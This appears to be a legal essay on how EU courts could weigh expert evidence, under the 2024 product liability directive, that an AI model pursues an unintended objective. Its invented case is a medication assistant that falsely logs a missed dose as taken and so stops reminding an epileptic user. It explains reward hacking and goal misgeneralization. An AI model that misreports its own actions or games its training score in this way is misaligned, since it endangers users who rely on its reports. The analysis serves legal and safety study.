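# How courts could weigh expert evidence about whether an AI model pursues an unintended objective

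## The liability rules and the kind of dispute they will meet

Product liability law requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their products. In the European Union, it has been based since 1985 on a directive, a law that requires Member States to write certain rules into their own statutes. Its central rule is liability without fault, which means that the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps that rule, replaces the 1985 directive and names software as a product. It applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it. In some future cases, expert witnesses are likely to face the unfamiliar question of whether an AI model was pursuing an objective that its developer never intended.

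In an invented case, a manufacturer sells a home medication assistant, a tablet dispenser with a sensor, a voice and a log. It runs on an AI model that the manufacturer licensed from another firm and trained further, scoring it on whether the log showed each dose as taken. A woman with epilepsy buys the assistant in 2027, soon after its launch. One evening she does not take her tablet. The assistant logs the dose as taken and, because the log is now complete, gives no second reminder. She has a seizure in the night and goes to hospital. She claims that the model pursues a complete log rather than getting her to take her medicine. The manufacturer replies that the only fault was the sensor misreading the drawer on one occasion.

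### Proof without carelessness

Under Article 10(1), the patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The assistant is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. National law sets the standard of proof, which is how convinced the judge must be.

The list does not include carelessness, which makes a large practical difference for a claim about an AI model. In an ordinary negligence action, the patient's lawyers would have to establish what a reasonable developer knew about training at the time, which tests it would have run, and where this company fell short. Under the directive, even a company that tested for months and followed every industry guideline owes compensation if the assistant was defective and caused the injury, unless it can prove one of a few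 defences.

The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, give the reasons for this arrangement. They are not binding as the articles are, but courts use them to interpret the law. In the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), recital 2 presents liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Recital 42 explains that the claimant must prove the three elements because the company is liable whether or not it was at fault. The legislators also accepted that the claimant usually knows far less than the manufacturer about how the product works, so they allowed courts to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the other side holds. In certain situations, a court must also presume a defect or a causal link unless the manufacturer disproves it.

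Recital 32 comes closest to addressing the patient's complaint. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company therefore cannot escape liability simply by pointing out that nobody programmed the false entry.

### Whom she can sue, and for what

The meaning of "product" under the 1985 directive had become uncertain for new technologies. Article 4 of the new directive includes software in the definition, whether it is stored on the device, runs in a remote data centre or is supplied by subscription, and recital 13 mentions AI systems by name. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of e-books or media files, or bare source code. A manufacturer who argued that a wrong log entry is only information would seem to have a weak case on these facts, because the running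 software produced the entry, and the entry switched off the reminder that might have prevented the seizure.

Article 8 makes both companies possible defendants. The company that sells the assistant is its manufacturer. The licensed model is a component, a term that covers intangible items and connected digital services as well as physical parts. The model's supplier is liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective, and if the seller built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The seller is liable for such a component too, so the patient can sue the seller without first working out whether the problem began in the supplier's original model or in the seller's further training. If both companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets her claim the whole sum from either and leaves them to divide it between themselves.

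If the supplier has its seat outside the Union, the patient can turn to the importer or the supplier's authorised representative or, if there is neither, to a firm that handles warehousing and dispatch. If the supplier released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, she has no claim against the supplier under the directive. The seller that built the free model into a commercial product remains liable for it under recital 15.

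As for damage, the European Union's legislators drew a closed list in Article 6:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and things that people use exclusively for their profession;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes.

The patient's seizure falls under the first item. She can recover her medical costs and lost income, and also compensation for pain and suffering to the extent her national law allows.

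Only natural persons have a right to compensation. A home-care firm that has to withdraw two hundred assistants and loses a contract cannot recover that loss under the directive, although a health insurer that paid the patient's hospital bill may take over her claim. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property or data, does not trigger liability even when the claimant is a private person. Neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself. These exclusions cover many of the harms people fear from AI systems. A financial assistant that drains its user's savings through bad trades, or a hiring tool that screens out older applicants, could be pursuing an unintended objective as plainly as any medication assistant, but the victim would have to rely on contract law, negligence or some other regime, all of which the directive leaves in place.

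The patient has three years to begin proceedings from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defectiveness and the company's identity. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which products, and in which countries

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. As first published, it covered products from after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive was to continue for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), of 7 May, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

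A single date may not determine which rules apply to software that changes after its sale. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly made available at the moment of the change, including when the change comes from an update or an AI system's continued learning. An assistant from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Many routine updates will not meet this test.

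The Member States have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. Most started late. In the newest full count, made less than four months before the deadline, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Of the other 24 states, twelve had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft. The lawyers knew of no public progress in the remaining five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

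Some of those figures will have changed since. Germany's bill was already in parliament at the time of the count, and on 1 December Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, on the German site ifun.de, that the new law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria had published a draft for consultation, but Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government still had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

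A state's delay in transposing the directive is a real problem for claimants, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A patient in such a state would normally sue under the old national statute and ask the judge to interpret it, as far as its wording allows, in line with the new directive. Outcomes will vary somewhat even among states that transpose the directive on time. Article 3 forbids them to give more or less protection than the directive does, except where the directive permits it, but national law still sets the standard of proof and the award for pain and suffering. Lanphear and colleagues expect the differences in awards to influence where claimants choose to file.

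In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased claims that depend on fault by requiring less evidence from claimants and presuming causation under certain conditions. It withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw little chance of agreement among governments (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). When Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In that debate the Commission defended the withdrawal and named the revised product liability rules among the laws that already partly cover the area (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

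### How training can produce the wrong objective

Knowing how developers produce a model helps make sense of the patient's accusation, even though it isn't obvious why a dispenser would pursue a goal involving paperwork.

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a sensor reading or a spoken sentence, into an output. No one writes the weights by hand. In the stage of training that matters here, the developer chooses many practice cases and a scoring rule, lets the model act on the cases, and has a program or a person score the results. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour a little more probable. The resulting weights contain no written statement of the model's purpose.

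An unintended objective is a result that a model's behaviour is organised to bring about but that its developer did not mean it to pursue. The term does not imply that the model has wishes or awareness. A chess program's moves are organised around winning in the same sense, because when the opponent blocks one plan, the program looks for another way to win.

An assistant can end up with such an objective when the company scores the wrong thing in training. The company wants the patient to take her tablets, but that is hard to observe. As a stand-in, or proxy, it scores whether the log shows each dose as taken. Suppose that in 100 practice evenings the simulated patient takes the tablet 95 times and refuses it five times. An assistant that logs what happened scores 95, while one that logs every dose as taken scores 100. The training algorithm uses only the score, so it will favour the second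 assistant. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Correcting the score does not remove the risk, because a model can also generalise wrongly from its practice cases. The company could score an entry only after checking it against the simulated patient's true behaviour. But if every simulated patient takes the tablet after a reminder or two, an assistant whose behaviour is organised around swallowed tablets scores 100, and so does one whose behaviour is organised around a complete log. The scoring is correct on every example but cannot distinguish the two assistants. Which one training produces depends on details that no one deliberately chose, and the difference appears only when a real patient opens the drawer and puts the tablet aside.

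Neither route is inevitable. The algorithm can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training, so if the assistant never logged a refused dose as taken, the flawed score could not have reinforced that behaviour. The supplier's earlier training may also have given the model a strong tendency to report accurately, which a short period of further training might not undo. A bad scoring rule therefore gives the patient a reason to suspect an unintended objective, but does not show that the model acquired one.

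Without an expert, she can point only to one false entry in a log. The entry fits her account and the manufacturer's equally well, because an honest assistant would write the same line if the sensor wrongly registered an empty drawer. Neither side has raised a third possibility, that the sensor worked and the model made a mistake. The two accounts differ in what they imply about other evenings and other homes. If the patient is right, false entries should appear wherever the log can be completed without the tablet being swallowed, whether or not the sensor is faulty. If the manufacturer is right, they should appear when the sensor fails and stop when someone replaces it. If she also sues the model's supplier, it would have its own reason to side with her on this point, because the seller chose to score the log.

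## Whether the claimant has to prove what the model was pursuing

The patient says the model pursues a complete log, and the manufacturer says the sensor misread the drawer. A court may be able to find the assistant defective without deciding which explanation is right, because the legal test concerns how safe a product is, regardless of why it falls short.

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Recital 30 bases the first test on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither this patient's hopes nor the manufacturer's internal targets determine whether the product is defective. The core definition is the same as in the 1985 directive, as Michot and Kristensen (2026) note in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, so judgments on the old text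 should remain useful.

The judge must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7(2) lists nine of them. Several help the patient. The specific needs of the intended users count, and some of these users have epilepsy. Reasonably foreseeable use also counts, and people buy a medication assistant because they forget tablets or put them off. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarm in recital 33, the judge also weighs its failure to do so. The manufacturer cannot rely on a leaflet warning that log entries may be wrong, since under recital 31 a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

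### The argument that the objective is irrelevant

The patient's lawyers could put their case in four steps:

1. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect.
2. The public may expect a medication assistant not to log a dose as taken, and drop the reminder, while the tablet is still in the drawer.
3. This assistant did so.
4. Its reason for doing so makes no difference, because liability does not depend on fault.

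If all four hold, the assistant was defective whatever the model was pursuing.

Recital 32, which keeps a manufacturer liable for harm from its product's unexpected behaviour, supports the last step. The legislators based this rule on the legitimate expectation that a product's software and algorithms will prevent hazardous behaviour. The manufacturer can reply that the rule follows a sentence about products that go on learning after sale, so it may not apply if the assistant's weights have not changed since then. But Article 7(1) applies to every product, and it would be strange to hold a company liable for dangerous behaviour that emerged after sale but not for dangerous behaviour present from the start.

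The second step is the weak one because it doesn't specify how often the assistant may make a false entry, and the directive sets no permitted failure rate. If the public may expect the assistant never to make such an entry, one is enough to prove the defect, and the manufacturer's story about the sensor is close to an admission. If the public may expect only that such entries are very rare, the patient needs evidence of how often they occur, and the events of a single evening are not enough.

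### Where the objective still matters

How often false entries occur depends heavily on their cause, as some invented figures show. Suppose a typical user leaves the tablet in the drawer on 5 evenings in 100, and on one in 1,000 of those evenings the sensor wrongly reports an empty drawer. The sensor alone then causes one false entry in 20,000 evenings, or about one in 55 years of nightly use. A model that completes the log whenever the tablet stays in the drawer makes about 18 false entries a year. A judge might tolerate one false entry in 55 years, although that rate still means five every evening across 100,000 homes. Eighteen a year in a single home would be very hard to defend. Evidence of an objective is therefore useful even to a claimant who does not strictly need it, because it helps a court predict from one false entry what the model will do on many other evenings.

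Evidence of what the model was pursuing can also help to connect the defect with the seizure. Suppose experts show that the assistant makes false entries when a user argues with it, but the patient said nothing on the evening of her seizure. If the pursuit of a complete log explains both the false entries in the laboratory and what the assistant did at home, the tests are relevant to her injury. Otherwise they may have uncovered a different fault. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) treats causation as a separate requirement that can be hard to meet, especially where software only prompts a person to take the harmful decision. The manufacturer could argue along these lines that the patient herself left the tablet where it was. Under Article 10(4), a court can sometimes presume the defect or the causal link, but only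 once she has shown that it is likely, so the same evidence matters there.

If training produced the objective, the assistant already had it on the day of sale, so the manufacturer will struggle to defend the claim by arguing that the defect arose later.

### Evidence from other copies

The patient may find it easier to prove what happens in other homes than what happened in her own on one evening. EU law already allows a court to reason from one product to another in some cases. The leading judgment is Boston Scientific (joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13), cited here in its Polish text, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba)* (2015).

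In July 2005 a company that sold pacemakers in Germany wrote to warn doctors that a sealing component might deteriorate over time. The battery could then run out early, and the pacemaker could stop stimulating the heart without warning. The company advised doctors to consider replacing the devices and offered free replacements. Two patients had theirs replaced that autumn. Nobody examined the old pacemakers before they were sent to be destroyed, so when the patients' health insurer sued for the cost of the surgery, it could not show that either one had been faulty. Another insurer sued over a defibrillator of a type whose magnetic switch could stick and stop the device from responding to a dangerous heart rhythm.

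The German Federal Court of Justice, which referred the cases, thought that a patient may in principle expect an implanted device's failure rate to be close to zero. The law firm Michelmores puts the risk of failure for the devices in these cases at 17 to 20 times the normal level. The EU Court of Justice held that expectations are particularly high for such devices because of what they do and how vulnerable their users are. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may therefore classify all of them as defective without finding the defect in the individual device.

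Commentators disliked the ruling's breadth. Bergkamp (2015) suggested in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* that the Court's test might be defective. Sanchez Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, worried that manufacturers would pass the cost on and price out poorer patients. The ruling's scope is also unclear. A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* describes its effect in terms of implantable devices, and Michelmores asked whether it applies outside medicine. A medication assistant is a borderline case because a missed tablet can put someone in hospital, but the assistant does not keep a patient's heart beating as a pacemaker does.

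Recital 30 of the new directive takes up the idea but is narrower in one respect. Once someone has *proved* a defect in one product, a court may extend that finding to the rest of its production series without separate proof for each item. In Boston Scientific, a potential defect across the series was enough. The legislators also introduced the rule to reflect the very high expectations people have of products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so the manufacturer can argue that it does not cover household products. Even if the patient succeeds on this point, she still has to link the defect to her seizure.

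In the pacemaker case, the evidence of a shared fault came from the seller's own letter. A court would take a recall of the assistant into account under Article 7(2), but under recital 34 the recall would not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. Under Article 7(3), releasing a better version is not sufficient to make the old one defective, so an update that quietly corrects the log would not by itself prove a defect.

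The directive does not define a production series, and the term is hard to apply to software. Two copies of a model with identical weights are in one way more alike than any two pacemakers, whose seals age at different speeds, but the weights are only part of what determines behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces a system's objectives to several stages of training, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives the model), users' requests and accumulated memories. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) similarly separates what the developer does in training from what the deploying company and the user add later.

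It makes sense to define the series by the fault, which an expert can do by swapping parts. Suppose the manufacturer ships the same weights with two system prompts. One tells the assistant to keep the log complete, and the other tells it to keep reminding the user until the tablet has left the drawer. With the first prompt, the patient's version makes a false entry in 80 of 100 trials. If it does so in 78 of 100 with the second, the fault occurs with either prompt, so every copy with those weights belongs to the series for this purpose. If it does so in only 2, the series consists of the copies that have both the weights and the first prompt. The expert should repeat the test with different sensor software and with the memory of a different household.

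Evidence that one version of a model has a problem doesn't establish that a version with updated weights has it too, until someone tests the new version. It also doesn't establish the problem in products from other companies that license the supplier's original model, because the seller's further training may have created the problem and those products never went through that training.

### Three things an expert might mean

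An expert who tells the court that the model "was trying to complete the log" could be making any of three claims:

- The model repeatedly does X. Here, it logs doses as taken while the tablet is in the drawer.
- A goal G, a complete log, is the best predictor of what the model does in new situations.
- Something inside the model represents G, and this representation causes the behaviour.

Repetition is the easiest to prove. The expert needs the version of the model that was running on the evening of the seizure, a sensor known to be working, and enough trials to estimate a rate. The expert does not have to identify a goal. The model might make the false entries because it pursues a complete log, because it handles one type of drawer signal badly, or out of a habit with no further purpose.

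The claim about prediction is harder, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known demonstration, in which an agent learned to play a simple video game. The agent had to cross a level full of obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, which was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

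Collecting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward on every training level, so success on those levels could not distinguish the two objectives. Even success with a moved coin can mislead, because the coin is often on the way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels when the coin was no longer in its usual place, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent.

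Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left others, such as "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues separated these two by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, as expected if its goal was "go right". The expert in the patient's case should likewise write down the rival goals and what the model would do under each, then create situations in which those predictions differ. For example, the expert could test a case where a carer mistakenly marks the dose as taken while the tablet is plainly still in the drawer. A model that pursues swallowed tablets should query the entry or remind the patient, whereas one that pursues a complete log would have no reason to do either.

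Predictions of this kind do not have to be perfect. In a maze version of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so "go to yellow things" predicted its choices well but not perfectly.

Langosco and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the claim. They compare two probabilities for an observed series of moves:

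P(moves | some goal) = the sum, over all candidate goals, of P(goal) × P(moves | goal)

P(moves | no goal) = the sum, over all candidate fixed routines, of P(routine) × P(moves | routine)

If the first is larger on average, the behaviour is goal-directed. If the agent also scores badly on the task it was trained for, it is competently pursuing the wrong thing. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably walked to where its target used to be, and a probability of 0.067 to an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

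That is the difference between the patient's account and a simple mistake by the model. Nobody can do the full calculation for a product like the assistant, so an expert witness can offer only an informal version. The full version requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

To prove the claim about an internal cause, the expert would have to find the representation, alter it, and show that the false entries change as predicted while other behaviour stays much the same. Whether interpretability methods can do this is a separate question, but the coin experiment shows why finding a representation is not enough. In training, the agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated the remaining reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just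 before the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. An expert who had examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but the actor's moves took the agent straight through it.

To prove a defect, the patient will usually only need to show that the behaviour repeats, and on a strict view of what the public may expect, she does not need even that. She needs the claim about prediction when she wants to extend the test results to the evening in her own case, which nobody can rerun exactly, or to copies of the model with other prompts. She never strictly needs to prove the internal cause. Recital 48 says that complexity can justify easier proof, and its example is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. Evidence of an internal cause could still help her if the manufacturer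 argues that each false entry in the tests had a separate, accidental cause.

Scholars disagree about whether AI systems have goals at all. Arbel and colleagues hold that AI systems pursue goals of their own, on pragmatic grounds that do not depend on consciousness. Hilbert, who writes mainly about American lawsuits, sees an AI system's output as a composite of human intentions and thinks courts can trace the human decisions without settling anything about the machine's. The dispute matters to the patient only because what she has to prove depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, tests of behaviour can establish it. If it has to be an internal cause, she needs evidence from inside the model. If it has to be a mental state like a person's, it is hard to say what would prove it, but Article 7 does not require her to prove that, so a manufacturer's expert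 does not answer her claim by testifying that models do not really want anything.

### What was "unintended", and according to what

The word "unintended" adds a claim about what the manufacturer intended, which is easy to make after an accident. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argued that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, since a well-aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Intentions are not directly observable, and "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader aim, a consequence that someone expected, or an outcome that they would have endorsed. After a disaster, one can always choose the meaning that makes the result unintended, so "misalignment" explains every failure and no test can refute it. Großmann therefore wants the intention fixed beforehand, and compares this with negligence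 law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time.

Negligence is a poor comparison here because the manufacturer's liability does not depend on what it could have known, unless a defence makes that relevant. The objection also does not affect the four-step argument, because "less safe than the public may expect" does not refer to anyone's intention. The objection does apply to an expert who reasons backwards from the seizure to the false entry, and from there to an unintended objective. To avoid this, the expert has to name a standard that existed before the accident, and several could serve.

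Product descriptions are the most natural choice. If the box says that the assistant "keeps reminding you until you have taken your tablet", the purpose is public, dated and clear. The judge also has to consider the product's presentation under Article 7(2) anyway. But marketing is often vaguer, and a promise to "support your routine" is compatible with almost any behaviour.

Internal specifications are usually more precise. A specification might allow the software to log a dose as taken only after the sensor has registered an open drawer and an empty compartment, which would settle what the engineers meant. The patient will not have this document unless the manufacturer hands it over.

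Instructions can come from the manufacturer or the user. If the patient had told the assistant to stop nagging her, the missing reminder might be what she asked for, but the false entry would not be.

The scoring rule used in training is the most exact record, but also the most likely to mislead. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward the agent was trained on. The manufacturer rewarded complete logs, so by that definition a model that pursues a complete log is doing what its maker intended. Langosco and colleagues treat a badly chosen reward as a separate problem, which is reasonable in research but would help the defence in court. The patient's expert should take the intended purpose from the product description and the specification, and use the scoring rule to explain how the model came to depart from it.

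## What the manufacturer must disclose

The manufacturer holds most of what the patient's expert would want to examine, namely the specification, the training records, the test results and the model. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, the patient can ask the court for disclosure if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim for compensation plausible. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

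The patient has to sue first, because Article 9 applies only to proceedings already before a court. Paragraph 7 leaves any earlier right to disclosure to national law, and Germany's bill to transpose the directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), adds no such right. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one in his opinion for the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner* (2026). He argued that a company that knows a court can force disclosure has a reason to show its evidence voluntarily, if only to deter a claimant whose case is hopeless. This is persuasive for a cracked bottle, which will still exist when the case begins, but less so for software, because an update may replace the patient's version months before she sues.

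The right also covers only claims under the directive. If the patient added a negligence claim in Germany, she apparently could not use the right for that claim. Wagner thinks nobody could explain this distinction. The withdrawn *AI Liability Directive* would have set disclosure rules for fault-based claims about high-risk AI systems.

### Making the claim plausible

The directive does not define plausibility, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The German government's notes to its bill say that a claimant will usually have shown plausibility if the facts she alleges would, if true, meet every condition of liability, and if concrete signs make it somewhat probable that she has a claim. To support this, the government cites a 2023 judgment on a similar rule in competition law.

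The patient only has to show that the claim for compensation is plausible, and a hidden objective is not an element of that claim. A false entry, an untouched tablet and a hospital record from the same night could be enough. The objective matters when the judge decides which evidence is relevant. If a misread sensor is the only serious explanation, the judge may order the manufacturer to hand over only the sensor data and the log. To get the training records as well, the patient needs some reason to suspect the model.

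She can look for one without inside access. Suppose the pharmacy gave her 60 tablets and the log shows 60 doses taken in 60 days, but seven tablets remain. At least seven entries are then false, so the manufacturer can no longer blame a single misreading. A sensor that fails repeatedly could still explain all seven. To check this, she could buy a second assistant and leave the tablets in the drawer for a month. If the second assistant also logs them as taken, a fault in one sensor is no longer a good explanation, although a bad sensor design might be.

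The most helpful finding for her would be that the false entries depend on something other than the drawer. If they cluster on evenings when she told the assistant to stop asking, she would have good reason to suspect the model, because her words should not affect a sensor. Similar complaints from other homes would also help. General research showing that models can learn the wrong objective would add little, since it applies to every product that contains a trained model.

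Even without a lawsuit, she can ask the manufacturer for a copy of her personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the directive leaves intact. That copy should include the dose log.

### Which evidence bears on the objective

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need after an AI agent, a system that acts on its own through software tools, has caused harm. It recommends activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. For the medication assistant, this approach suggests asking for the following.

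| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the evening, including sensor readings and any reasoning text | Whether the sensor reported an empty drawer before the assistant made the entry | Why the model made the entry, if the sensor was working |
| The exact model version, its system prompt and the surrounding software | Which system the expert has to test | How that system behaves, until someone runs it |
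| Training tasks and scoring rules | Whether a false entry earned a better score than an honest one | Whether the model actually learned to make false entries |
| Internal test results | How often false entries occurred before launch, and when | Behaviour in situations that nobody tested |
| Incident reports and complaints | Whether the same thing happened in other homes | The true rate, since many users will not notice a false entry |
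| Earlier interpretability work | Whether engineers had found an internal representation of a complete log | Whether that representation caused the entries, unless they also altered it |
| Access to run or inspect the model | What the model does where the rival explanations predict different behaviour | What happened in the patient's home that evening |

The sensor readings are the easiest item to provide and could settle the most. If they show a tablet in the compartment at 21:04 and the log records the dose as taken at 21:05, the manufacturer's explanation fails. That still does not prove the model was at fault. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that gives good advice until a limit on data requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders, and then gives only generic advice. Someone who saw only the answers might blame the model. The code that passes the drawer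 signal to the assistant's model could similarly have lost the signal, so the patient should ask for that code and its logs too.

Training records are more useful when combined with test results. If the company saved copies of the model at several points during training, an expert could check whether false entries became more common over time. But even complete records may not identify the cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

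Her requests also have to be reasonably narrow. Under recital 42, courts should prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant information, and under recital 43, national law determines how specific a request must be. A request for "all documents about the model's training" would probably fail. She would do better to ask for the scoring rule and practice cases for dose logging in the version installed on the evening of the seizure.

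German business groups still fear fishing expeditions. The chambers of commerce paper *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (DIHK, 2026) argues that the new rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and will force companies to produce elaborate documentation. Wagner answers that EU legislators have already settled the matter and Germany has to transpose what they adopted.

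The courts' workload is a more practical worry. In its cost estimate, the government assumed that claimants would request disclosure in 10 per cent of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes on average. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, called 30 minutes obviously too low. An argument about access to an AI model could easily take days.

The manufacturer can also request evidence under Article 9(2) if it shows that it needs the evidence to defend itself, and the same limits of necessity and proportionality apply. It would want the dispenser, because its defence depends on the sensor. It might also want her pharmacy records, her history of seizures, and any messages in which she mentioned skipping a dose. She should therefore keep the dispenser and, if she can, stop it from updating. If she fails to disclose something, the directive does not presume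 that the product was safe, and national law determines the consequences.

### New experiments and access to the weights

Under recital 42, disclosure includes documents the defendant has to create "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". The legislators took this idea from competition law. In 2016 the European Commission found that 15 truck manufacturers had colluded on prices between 1997 and 2011. Truck buyers asked a court in Barcelona for data that would let them compare recommended prices before, during and after the cartel. The manufacturers objected that this would require them to create a new document.

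The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the buyers' argument in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-163/21* (2022), known as PACCAR. It reasoned that raw documents would only partly meet a claimant's needs, so a defendant may have to compile or classify the data it holds. A national court must still check that the cost and workload are not disproportionate. Imgarten (2022), in *Disclosure of Evidence in Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, stresses that this check requires balancing the interests in each case.

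The patient can therefore ask for a table of every evening when the assistant logged a dose as taken while the sensor still registered a tablet, covering every home with her version. The manufacturer has the data and only needs to sort it. Lanphear and colleagues expect this duty to compile evidence to be new to many defendants, and they report that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's existing rule on producing documents.

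It is much less clear whether a court could order the manufacturer to run the model through 500 simulated evenings with the tablet in the drawer. Neither Article 9 nor the corresponding paragraph of the German bill mentions experiments.

The manufacturer would first argue from the wording that compiling or classifying evidence rearranges what already exists, whereas an experiment produces new results. The reasoning in PACCAR also fits badly. The judges pointed out that a company in a cartel knows what it has done and its victim does not, but a manufacturer may not know what its model pursues. The experiments would also have no obvious stopping point, because each one tends to suggest another.

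The patient would answer that disclosure is meant to correct an imbalance of information, and that only the manufacturer can run the version that was in her home. Running 500 simulated evenings might also cost less than sorting a year of logs from 100,000 homes. Her lawyers could argue that the weights already determine how the model responds, apart from some randomness, so running it only retrieves information the company already has. That argument is too broad, because it would also mean that a manufacturer with a spare car in its warehouse already has the results of every crash test that could be performed on it.

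A ruling on data protection gives the claimant some support. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company then gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be one. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. With a large AI model, a company can usually find that out only by experiment, running the model on altered inputs. But the ruling supports the claimant only by analogy, because it concerned a duty under the GDPR to explain a decision to the person affected, while Article 9 concerns the disclosure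 of evidence.

On balance, the wording favours the manufacturer if the patient asks it to run new experiments, but she has a better argument if she asks for access to the model so that her own expert can run them.

The weights are a file that already exists, so the claimant does not need the rule about new documents. In PACCAR, the judges relied on the competition directive's definition of evidence, which includes any object containing information, whatever the medium. The product liability directive does not define evidence, but its legislators took the rule on new documents from the same line of law, and a court could well adopt the competition directive's definition too. An expert examining the weights would then be doing much the same as an engineer examining a defective brake.

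The manufacturer's best reply is that internal access is disproportionate and unnecessary. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an engineer who examines a brake does not gain the ability to manufacture it. The patient can also prove a defect without internal evidence, so it is hard for her to show that she needs it, unless the manufacturer blames a string of accidents or its own expert relies on such evidence.

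A court could grant access in stages. The patient's expert would first run behavioural tests on the right version of the model, choosing the sensor readings, the user's words and the system prompt. These tests would run on the manufacturer's own computers, so the weights would stay there. If the results leave a real dispute that internal evidence could resolve, the expert could then examine the model's computations on the same computers, under supervision and without making a copy. This second stage can matter a great deal. In an audit experiment at the AI company Anthropic, the teams that found a planted objective were those with access to the weights and training data.

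### Evidence that others hold or nobody kept

The manufacturer may not have the model's weights. If the supplier hosts the model and the manufacturer trained it further through an online service, the manufacturer can use the model but cannot inspect its weights. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The patient could argue that this includes anything the manufacturer's contract entitles it to request from the supplier, but the directive does not settle this.

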